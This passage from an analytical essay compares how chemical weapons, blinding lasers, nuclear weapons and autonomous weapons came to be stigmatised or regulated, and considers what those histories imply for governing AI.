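The criterion also covers poisons that nobody thought to list. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Chemists had made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, but abandoned it because the safe dose was too hard to control. The OPCW's director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, replied that its origin was irrelevant. Any toxic chemical used to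 kill through its toxicity is a chemical weapon.

Inspectors can't investigate every chemical company's intentions, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The thresholds below come from the convention's verification annex, and the inspection figures come from the OPCW.

| Category | What it contains | Yearly amount at which a plant generally has to be declared | Inspections in 2025 |
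|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin and VX, and toxins such as ricin, with almost no civilian use | 100 grams. A whole country may hold at most one tonne | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Other agents and ingredients, with modest civilian uses | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | 30 tonnes | 10 |
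| Other plants | Makers of ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in most cases | 130 |

Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW, and inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations. The system depends heavily on national law, but OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) counts 62 members with only partial legislation or none. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

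The general purpose criterion defines what is illegal, and the schedules only determine where inspectors go. Chlorine is on no schedule, and because it is not an organic chemical, a company that makes only chlorine does not have to declare its plant. Members must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but inspectors do not routinely check those stocks. These omissions spared ordinary businesses and police forces much paperwork, but the ban later proved weakest in these areas.

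The permitted purposes also leave room for dispute. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid aerosol, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. The convention's members did not narrow that purpose until 2021, when they decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

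### What the chemical industry gained and lost

The American chemical industry opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but by the 1980s it was helping to write the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade group, advised negotiators for years, and companies in several countries opened plants for trial inspections. In 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra, where the industry's representatives publicly supported a complete ban.

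Their reputation was one motive. Iraq had bought equipment and ingredients for its gas programme from Western companies, and a German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Manufacturers that had no part in such programmes risked sharing the disgrace. The stigma even affected sales to their own government. In 1990 two American manufacturers, Mobay and Occidental Chemical, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas shells, though the sale would have been legal.

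Inspectors might learn chemical companies' trade secrets, and declarations would take time and money, so the companies pressed for strict confidentiality rules, limits on what inspectors could see, and thresholds high enough to exempt most small users. They largely got what they asked for. They also gained a uniform set of rules where there had been a patchwork of national export controls, although those controls did not disappear.

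Trade gave chemical manufacturers another reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Starting three years after it came into force, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Countries that stayed out of the mine ban, by contrast, lost no comparable trade.

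The negotiators also promised to protect peaceful uses of chemistry. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, lists encouraging peaceful chemistry among members' obligations, along with the prohibitions. The promise mattered to developing countries, which suspected that arms control would become an excuse to deny them technology.

The chemical industry's support for the ban is weaker evidence that stigma can defeat commercial interests than it might seem, because the ban took away almost no sales. Chemical companies made their money from plastics, fertilizers, drugs and solvents, while armies mostly produced nerve gas in their own factories. Negotiators still achieved something by drafting a ban that left these businesses alone, since a less careful treaty could easily have turned one of the world's largest industries against them.

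### The narrow ban on blinding lasers

Lasers raised the same problem, though the industry was smaller and the technology more directly military. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, count roughly thirty countries whose armed forces took an interest in lasers from the mid-1960s onwards. Soldiers use them to measure distances, guide munitions, communicate and train. A strong laser can also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, but it can blind people too, since their eyes are usually unprotected.

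Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s as one of several "future weapons", but gave them little attention while napalm was causing terrible burns in wars. Sweden and Switzerland took up the issue again in 1986. The ICRC joined them in 1989 and held four meetings of medical, technical and legal experts over the next two years. The ICRC relied on persuading officials instead of shaming them in public, and the campaign was much smaller than the later one against landmines.

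Opponents of a ban could ask why blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The ICRC and its allies answered that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could restore sight, and that blinded veterans would need lifelong support. They also relied on the fear of blindness, which anyone can imagine by closing their eyes, even though most people have never seen a laser wound. This fear let them condemn a weapon with hardly any victims, a difficulty landmine campaigners never faced.

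The governments disagreed about what to forbid. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would not have broken the law. The Americans had first opposed any ban but had since become leading supporters of one, which gave them considerable influence. Their position prevailed in a closed meeting, and governments adopted the protocol in Vienna in October 1995.

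The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons also have other combat functions. It protects naked eyes and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not eyes behind binoculars or gunsights. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack sensors remain lawful. The ban doesn't cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use, though soldiers must take all feasible precautions to avoid causing it.

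The laser ban depends on what a laser's designers intended, whereas the chemical ban depends on what the holder of a chemical such as chlorine intends to do with it. The designers' intent is easier to establish because engineers leave specifications and test results. But an army could buy a powerful "sensor-blinding" laser and use it on people. The protocol has no inspectors to detect this, and it does not forbid production.

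No army has made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal, so the ban has held so far. It is hard to say how much the stigma contributed, because the United States gave up a weapon that few of its commanders had asked for and kept every laser they relied on. Still, governments had spent money on such weapons, and a Chinese company was advertising one for export in 1995.

### Syria

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention was known to have used chemical weapons during the convention's first fifteen years (Caves and Carus 2022, *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*). Syria was not a member when sarin killed about 1,400 people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria disarm instead, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. Price pointed out that some 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not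 brought any government close to intervening.

By the following year, inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*), and the declaration turned out to be false. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could still lawfully buy. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, three chemical weapons sites in 2018. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

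None of these measures clearly stopped the attacks, and Assad fell in December 2024 for other reasons. The new government has let investigators in, but the clean-up is slow. By March 2026, only 7 of the 26 problems the OPCW had found in Syria's declarations had been settled, and more than 100 sites might still need a visit. In January 2026, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day, the officials said that someone had removed the cylinders in December and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. There has been progress since. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August.

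The United States has been inconsistent in its commitment to the ban on chemical weapons. *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026) describes how Washington dropped the sanctions after Assad's fall, as it normalized relations with Damascus. By October 2026, the United States had also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

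E-International Relations notes that many commentators thought the norm against chemical weapons had survived Syria's use of them, even though the punitive strikes threatened in 2013 never came, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and prosecutions seemed unlikely. They judged survival too leniently, because we learn nothing from a norm's survival if no unpunished violation can count against it. Price made a more testable claim in 2013, that there was no "stampede" of governments waiting to copy Syria.

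### Poisonings and tear gas

His prediction has held up only in part. No government has openly defended a chemical attack since then, but more governments have been accused of one. In 2017 assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. In 2018 someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English town of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. The Conversation's *How chemical weapons became taboo and why they still are* notes how strong this reaction was for an attempted assassination rather than a mass-casualty attack. Using a nerve agent evidently caused a bigger scandal than using a gun would have.

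The war in Ukraine has tested the ban with a much milder substance, the tear gas CS, which police in many countries use against rioters. The convention allows this but forbids soldiers to use CS as a method of warfare, because troops under a cloud of gas cannot wait to find out whether it is lethal before they respond, and because tear gas can drive them out of cover into gunfire. The drafters knew of the problem because the United States had used tear gas in Vietnam while denying that this was chemical warfare.

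The OPCW published three reports on samples from the Ukrainian front between November 2024 and June 2025, and in each case two laboratories working separately found CS, a tear gas. Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals, and the OPCW did not say who had used them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, nevertheless described such findings as confirmation of Russian use (FDD 2025). The OPCW's members have given it a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine.

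Ukraine therefore investigated a 2024 attack itself, with technical help from the OPCW. In its 79-page report, Ukraine blamed Russian troops, and the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. In November 2026, 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, quotes a joint call for the "immediate cessation" of the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026).

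The consequences for Russia have been modest. In May 2024 the United States accused it of chemical attacks and sanctioned 12 entities and individuals, as listed in FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a November 2023 vote. This is the kind of loss of standing Adler-Nissen has in mind, but its causes surely included the invasion as a whole. Russia still denies the charge, so the stigma has some force, but it seems to have had little effect on soldiers with grenades that police forces buy in bulk.

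### What made purpose-based stigma workable

Both bans forbid something that people can recognize and condemn without technical knowledge. Voters don't need to understand nerve agents to be appalled by a family choking to death, or understand lasers to dread blindness. The legal definitions are complicated, but the moral claims behind them are short. Campaigners who propose bans on particular uses of AI would find it much harder to stigmatize a use that takes several paragraphs to explain.

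The forbidden use also had to be commercially unimportant, even though the technology was not. Chemical companies could give up nerve gas without losing their customers, and armies could give up blinding lasers and keep their laser rangefinders. When lawful and unlawful uses were easy to tell apart, the industry had a reason to support the stigma, because the distinction protected its reputation. This would not have worked if a chemical company had earned a third of its income from poison gas, or if making fertilizer had always produced sarin too.

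Banning only some uses of a technology also requires a way to tell them from the permitted ones. Chemical attacks leave traces in blood and soil, factories handle measurable quantities, and the worst agents have so few civilian uses that possession alone is incriminating. But inspectors can seldom prove who used a chemical that is widely sold. The protocol on blinding lasers has no such checks, and it has worked without them partly because few armies badly wanted the weapon.

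Time also helped the ban on chemical weapons. Nearly a century passed between the Hague declaration and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments had seen gas used in several wars before they agreed to inspections. The laser ban came faster and with hardly any victims, so a ban doesn't require a long history of suffering. But the laser ban covered a weapon nobody yet depended on, and its supporters could appeal to blindness, an injury everyone already understood.

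The breaches since 2013 show that this approach is weakest against ordinary substances, which are easier to obtain and explain away, and whose use shocks people less. Using a nerve agent on even one person still causes an international scandal, while using tear gas on a battlefield draws mostly statements. Assad surrendered much of his sarin under threat of attack, then relied mainly on chlorine, which nobody could ask Syria to give up.

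## What does the nuclear taboo forbid, and what does it leave alone?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nine now own them. Many scholars and officials partly credit a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that using these weapons first is wrong. The taboo doesn't forbid owning them or running power stations on uranium. It is narrower than the stigma on chemical weapons, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not even keep.

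### Why deterrence may not be enough

In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could "lay their hands upon them".

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, disputes the usual explanation for why Radford was wrong, which is that governments were deterred by the prospect of nuclear retaliation. Governments also held back when their enemies had no way to retaliate in kind. The United States did so in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, even as it was losing. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter Argentina from attacking British territory and Iraq from firing on American troops. Tannenwald suggests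 that such governments may have counted on the stigma to protect them.

Tannenwald defines the taboo as the belief that first use of nuclear weapons is wrong, because defining it as the record of non-use would make her argument circular. To find out whether officials held this belief, she studied what they said during four American wars in which the enemy could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

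She finds that no taboo existed in 1945. Secretary of War Henry Stimson later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the bombings.

Five years later, in the Korean War, a State Department official warned that the bomb had come to be seen as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that he was considering its use, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. The head of the US air force dropped the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River, barely marked it, and reported that only a nuclear weapon would work. Truman still did not use one, but the Joint Chiefs also had military objections, since they thought the stockpile too small to use in Asia and saw few good targets. Nuclear use was still far from unthinkable.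 In April 1951 Washington authorized its commander in Korea to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea.

Tannenwald doubts that President Nixon saw anything wrong with using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but Nixon had to deal with officials and a public who thought it was wrong. By 1991 the officials in charge seem to have taken restraint for granted. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell told the defence secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes," and the White House chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". President Bush had privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas.

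### Prudence, or only a tradition?

Sceptics can accept these quotations and still deny that they reveal a taboo. A president who worries about losing allies is being prudent, and many of the objections to using the bomb in Korea reflected this kind of prudence. Tannenwald replies that the allies would not have been so alarmed unless they already regarded the bomb as different from other weapons. This is a good reply, but it makes the stigma one consideration among several, which a desperate enough leader might override. The Gulf War is also a weak test, as she partly concedes, because the coalition could win with conventional forces.

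One sceptical view, published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, is that the taboo exists but national interest and domestic politics decide whether leaders obey it. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, each superpower could devastate the other, and that was reason enough for restraint. Tannenwald would not dispute this, which is why she chose to study wars in which deterrence did not apply.

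In a 2009 book, the political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position, describing non-use as a "tradition" that governments keep up largely because breaking it would damage their reputation, and that they might abandon if the stakes were high enough. On this account, leaders consider using nuclear weapons and decide against it, whereas under a true taboo they would hardly consider it. The record of the Korean War fits Paul's description better, while the Gulf War fits Tannenwald's. It is hard to conclude much more, because her evidence comes from one democracy and historians know far less about what Soviet or Chinese leaders said in private.

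### Would the public object?

If Americans had internalized a nuclear taboo, most would reject nuclear use even when it offers a military advantage. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this with a mock news story about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians, and the researchers randomly varied the odds of success. When both strikes had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

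Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a much bloodier choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They ran the experiment in July 2015 on a representative American sample and designed it to resemble Truman's decision in 1945, according to Stanford News (2017). In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on Iranian civilians to force a surrender. About 60% approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that almost as many approved when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

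Early in the Cold War, American officials expected foreigners to condemn a nuclear attack more strongly than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested this with surveys in the United States and India that randomly varied which country used the weapon. Support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, though Schwartz notes in Lawfare that none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons. These results suggest that Truman's advisers may have overestimated how strongly allied publics would condemn an attack, at least by today's standards.

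However, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey in 2020 and found less support when they first got people thinking about the ethics and law of killing civilians. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an overview from a Stanford research centre, likewise reports that Americans' attitudes shift with the arguments they encounter in the press. Many respondents evidently don't have a settled view. This fits poorly with the idea of a taboo, because people who had internalized one would not need reminding.

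Ordinary Americans, then, have no nuclear taboo in Price's strong sense. But the surveys don't show whether the people who would make the decision have one. In 2018 Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 old American wargames and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. The players raised practical objections and deterrence more often than ethics, so the wargames too are modest evidence for a taboo. Still, restraint does not seem to require a disgusted public as long as the few people in charge are unwilling to use the weapons. But a president who did want to use them could expect many voters to approve.

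### Why owning the bomb is still respectable

The United States built an enormous arsenal during the same decades in which its leaders came to think that they should not use it. Tannenwald attributes the buildup to the logic of deterrence. A threat works only if the enemy believes it, and as nuclear threats became harder to believe, strategists asked for new weapons and war plans to make the threats credible. A stigma on using a weapon can therefore coexist with heavy spending on it.

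Possessing nuclear weapons also brings prestige. Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb partly to show that France was still a great power. In May 1998, crowds in India and Pakistan took to the streets to celebrate their governments' nuclear tests, a reception no government would expect for a new nerve agent.

The taboo may have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died from disease and shortages of food and clean water. Tannenwald argues that people paid less attention to such methods because they were not nuclear. If she is right, campaigners who stigmatize one narrow practice risk making similar ones seem acceptable.

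### The bargain over civilian technology

Nuclear power gave many countries a legitimate reason to want reactors, fuel and trained physicists. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dealt with this through a trade. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to share it. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament.

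The technology's civilian value thus became a reason to accept restraint, and it still is. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They describe customers who receive fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves, though many of the agreements restrict enrichment without banning it.

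The bargain has only partly succeeded. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most other countries capable of building a bomb have not done so, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to stigma. Some had American protection, and others did not want to provoke their neighbours. Tannenwald points out that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons and gave up the idea without an American guarantee.

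### The attempt to stigmatize possession

Many governments without nuclear weapons concluded that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT would never disarm under it. In 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which came into force in January 2021. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess or use nuclear weapons, according to the text in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. Both that phrase and the strategy of negotiating a ban without the states that have the weapon recall the landmine campaign.

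| | First use | Possession | Civilian nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo | Condemned | Tolerated | Unaffected |
| NPT, 1968 | Not banned | Banned, except for five members | Protected, subject to inspection |
| TPNW, 2017 | Banned | Banned for all members | Protected |

By late 2026 the TPNW had 75 members and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries (allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026)). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as members, signatories or other supporters, even though the region contains five nuclear powers. But all nine nuclear-armed states and the countries under American nuclear protection stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*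 (2026)). The conference ended on 4 December with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)).

The nuclear powers have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the same conference, lists threats to use nuclear weapons, threats to resume testing, and "skyrocketing" spending among the developments of the past five years. When New START expired in February 2026, American and Russian strategic weapons were left without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that the number is likely to grow.

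The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, credits the TPNW with strengthening the norm against nuclear use but concedes that it has not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents consider the treaty divisive and argue that it could undermine the NPT. Five years is a short time to judge a treaty. But the United States came to observe much of the mine ban without joining it, and no nuclear power has made a comparable concession to the TPNW. The obvious difference is that nuclear-armed governments believe their survival depends on nuclear weapons.

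### Nuclear lessons for AI

AI researchers and politicians often compare AI with nuclear technology, since both have peaceful uses and could cause a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. They cover the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Moral condemnation is not a main subject in any of these areas. Norms appear mostly as a fallback for when governments can't verify an agreement.

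Hatz acknowledges the standard objections to the nuclear analogy for AI: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, it consists largely of software, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, for example as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Governments might likewise reject an AI agreement that froze one country's lead. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that nuclear controls would work on AI. Hatz also selected works that already used a nuclear case to make recommendations, so their number is weak evidence of how many researchers find the comparison persuasive.

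Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls rely on a sharp line between civil and military programmes, and that AI has no such line. For the purposes of stigma, this is the most damaging objection. Power stations do not need bomb-grade uranium, so a country that makes it invites suspicion. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, with no separate military component for inspectors to find. Nuclear controls also apply to a few governments, whereas companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

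Klyman and Piliero make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound more natural than it is. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and India made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Negotiators had to decide what to forbid, and inspectors have to keep checking. Inspectors can at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a high level is evidence of its intentions, but nobody can take a similar measurement of an AI model.

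Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced computer chips as the counterpart to uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it. A data centre's computing power also indicates how capable a model its owner could train, but not how the owner intends to use it. Limits on chips would therefore suit a ban on building certain systems at all, which is closer to the TPNW than to the nuclear taboo. The TPNW has so far had the least effect on the countries that matter most.

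Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than technology. They suggest, for instance, that the United States and China jointly promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. A stigma on that practice would resemble the nuclear taboo, which has never stopped anyone from building a bomb. Governments could keep the technology and would lose standing only for misusing it. Such a stigma would do little for people who fear that a sufficiently advanced system could escape its developers' control, because they object to building the system, whatever its owners intend.

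Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima at the time, according to Tannenwald's history. This contradicts some of the works Hatz reviewed, which also contrast the present disagreement about AI with a united reaction to Hiroshima. Tannenwald finds that American opinion had turned against first use of nuclear weapons by 1954. She attributes the taboo largely to protest movements, the UN and governments without nuclear weapons, which campaigned for it despite American resistance. So a disaster need not create a stigma by itself, and opponents of AI would have to campaign in much the same way even after an AI disaster.

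Campaigners would also have to convince people that there is a line between acceptable and unacceptable AI. Tannenwald argues that the division between nuclear and conventional weapons was a political achievement, because some nuclear weapons are small and many officials wanted to treat them as ordinary explosives. The stigma still came to cover nuclear weapons of every size. A line for AI could be similarly artificial and still work, but a breach would be harder to notice. A company may train, sell and update a general-purpose model for years without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion.

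## Why has the campaign against autonomous weapons found stigma hard to apply?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. In 2013 a coalition that included veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban before armies came to depend on such weapons. The campaign is the closest there is to a test of the landmine campaign's methods on an AI technology. It is an easy test in one respect, because the campaigners want to restrict weapons but not the image recognition and navigation software that civilian products also use. Yet they have not won a treaty in thirteen years, while the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each won one in about five.

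### A function instead of a device

Rosert and Sauer compared this campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers to find out why it had stalled. They found that opponents of autonomous weapons had recruited allies in much the same way as earlier campaigners, but their message about the weapons was less convincing and governments were negotiating in an unfavourable forum. The table gives the main differences as of 2020.

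| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the campaign | A recognizable device | A device designed to blind | A function that engineers can add to almost any weapon |
| Characteristic injury | Lost feet and legs | Blindness | None |
| Evidence of harm | Hospital records and photographs | Hardly any victims, but a familiar injury | No images or data on victims |
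| Older rule to build on | Spare civilians | Cause no needless suffering | Neither rule clearly applies |
| Forum | Left the consensus talks | Consensus talks | Consensus talks |
| Governments in the lead | Canada | Sweden and France | None |

Autonomy is hard to condemn in a claim as short and clear as "mines maim civilians" or "blinding is cruel," because it comes in degrees and the same weapon may have more of it in one task than in another. A drone that picks its own targets can look identical to one that a pilot steers remotely, and it leaves the same wounds, so surgeons could not single out its victims as they did the victims of mines.

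Campaigners also need a clear line between what is shameful and what is not. Some air defence systems have fired at incoming missiles automatically for decades, and few people object to them. Condemning all autonomy would include these systems, and any narrower target would need explaining.

Campaigners used the phrase "killer robots" to simplify the issue. It attracted the press, which often illustrated its stories with pictures from the *Terminator* films, but it also let opponents dismiss the issue as science fiction. That dismissal is less convincing now. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. But campaigners still have no equivalent of the photographs of amputees, because a picture of a wrecked house does not show whether a person or a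 machine chose it as a target.

### What if the machines improve?

Campaigners first argued that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, an argument that had worked against mines and cluster munitions. The distinction often depends on context. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats, and a program that recognizes rifles cannot distinguish the two.

In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilian deaths but advise against making it the main argument against the weapons. The objection would no longer hold if engineers improved the software enough, and autonomous weapons might one day comply with the laws of war better than remotely piloted ones. Governments could also partly answer the objection by using the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas. And anyone who objects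 only to civilian deaths seems to accept that a machine may kill soldiers.

A treaty banned cluster munitions despite promises of better fuses, which proved disappointing. Opponents of autonomous weapons cannot assume that better software will disappoint too. Future tests might show that these weapons make fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers, and a campaign based on the danger to civilians would then have to support them.

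### Human dignity and human control

Rosert and Sauer would rather base the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. They argue that a machine doesn't understand what it means to take a life, so when it decides to kill someone, it treats that person as a data point. They draw a parallel with the German constitution, which forbids treating human beings as objects. The argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and it would still apply if the weapons became more accurate.

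Critics object that the victim is equally dead whether a person or a machine made the choice. Rosert and Sauer reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. This is not very persuasive, because an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't recognize its victims as individuals either. Their better reply is that when no soldier carries the burden of having killed, a society may stop caring about the killing done in its name. But that is a prediction about how societies behave, and evidence could show it to be false, which is a risk the appeal to dignity was supposed to avoid.

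Another common complaint is that "dignity" is vague. Rosert and Sauer point out that the laws of war already rely on vague terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", and that this has not made them useless. They also think appeals to dignity fit public opinion. In surveys they cite, 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, and 71% of Germans in 2018 opposed handing control of weapons to AI. They believe most of these people were reacting instinctively rather than on legal grounds. They may be right, but the polls don't measure how firm the reaction is, and Americans' views on nuclear weapons proved easy to shift.

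Their other main proposal is that governments accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon, instead of trying to ban one category. This avoids having to define a killer robot, and the campaign had begun to adopt the idea by 2019.

A duty to keep weapons under human control works better as law than as a campaign message. Unlike owning landmines, control is a matter of degree. An officer who approves a new target every few seconds is in some sense exercising it, so almost any government can claim to comply. Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that human control is important and that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Campaigners would struggle to shame a government for breaking a rule that it defines for itself.

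### Did the campaigners overdo it?

In *When stigmatization does not work* (*AI & Society*, 2023), Solovyeva and Hynek argue that strong stigma is not the best strategy against every weapon. They think it worked against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers because those weapons were simple enough to describe honestly in a sentence or two.

Solovyeva and Hynek sort weapons by how much of an attack they carry out alone and how complex their behaviour is. A landmine needs nobody to set it off, but it follows a very simple script, exploding under pressure. A Predator drone can navigate by itself, but a person decides when to fire. The Harpy finds and attacks its target alone, but it also follows a script, and it hunts radars, not people. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that uses AI to choose human targets and attack them without a person's involvement.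 They argue that the popular image of the killer robot blurs all these differences.

Solovyeva and Hynek describe the campaign as a case of "over-securitization". To securitize an issue is to present it as an urgent threat. Campaigners did this with so many allies and such frightening comparisons that the public got a distorted picture, which governments could easily dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest that a debate among experts, aimed at modest rules every government could accept, might work better.

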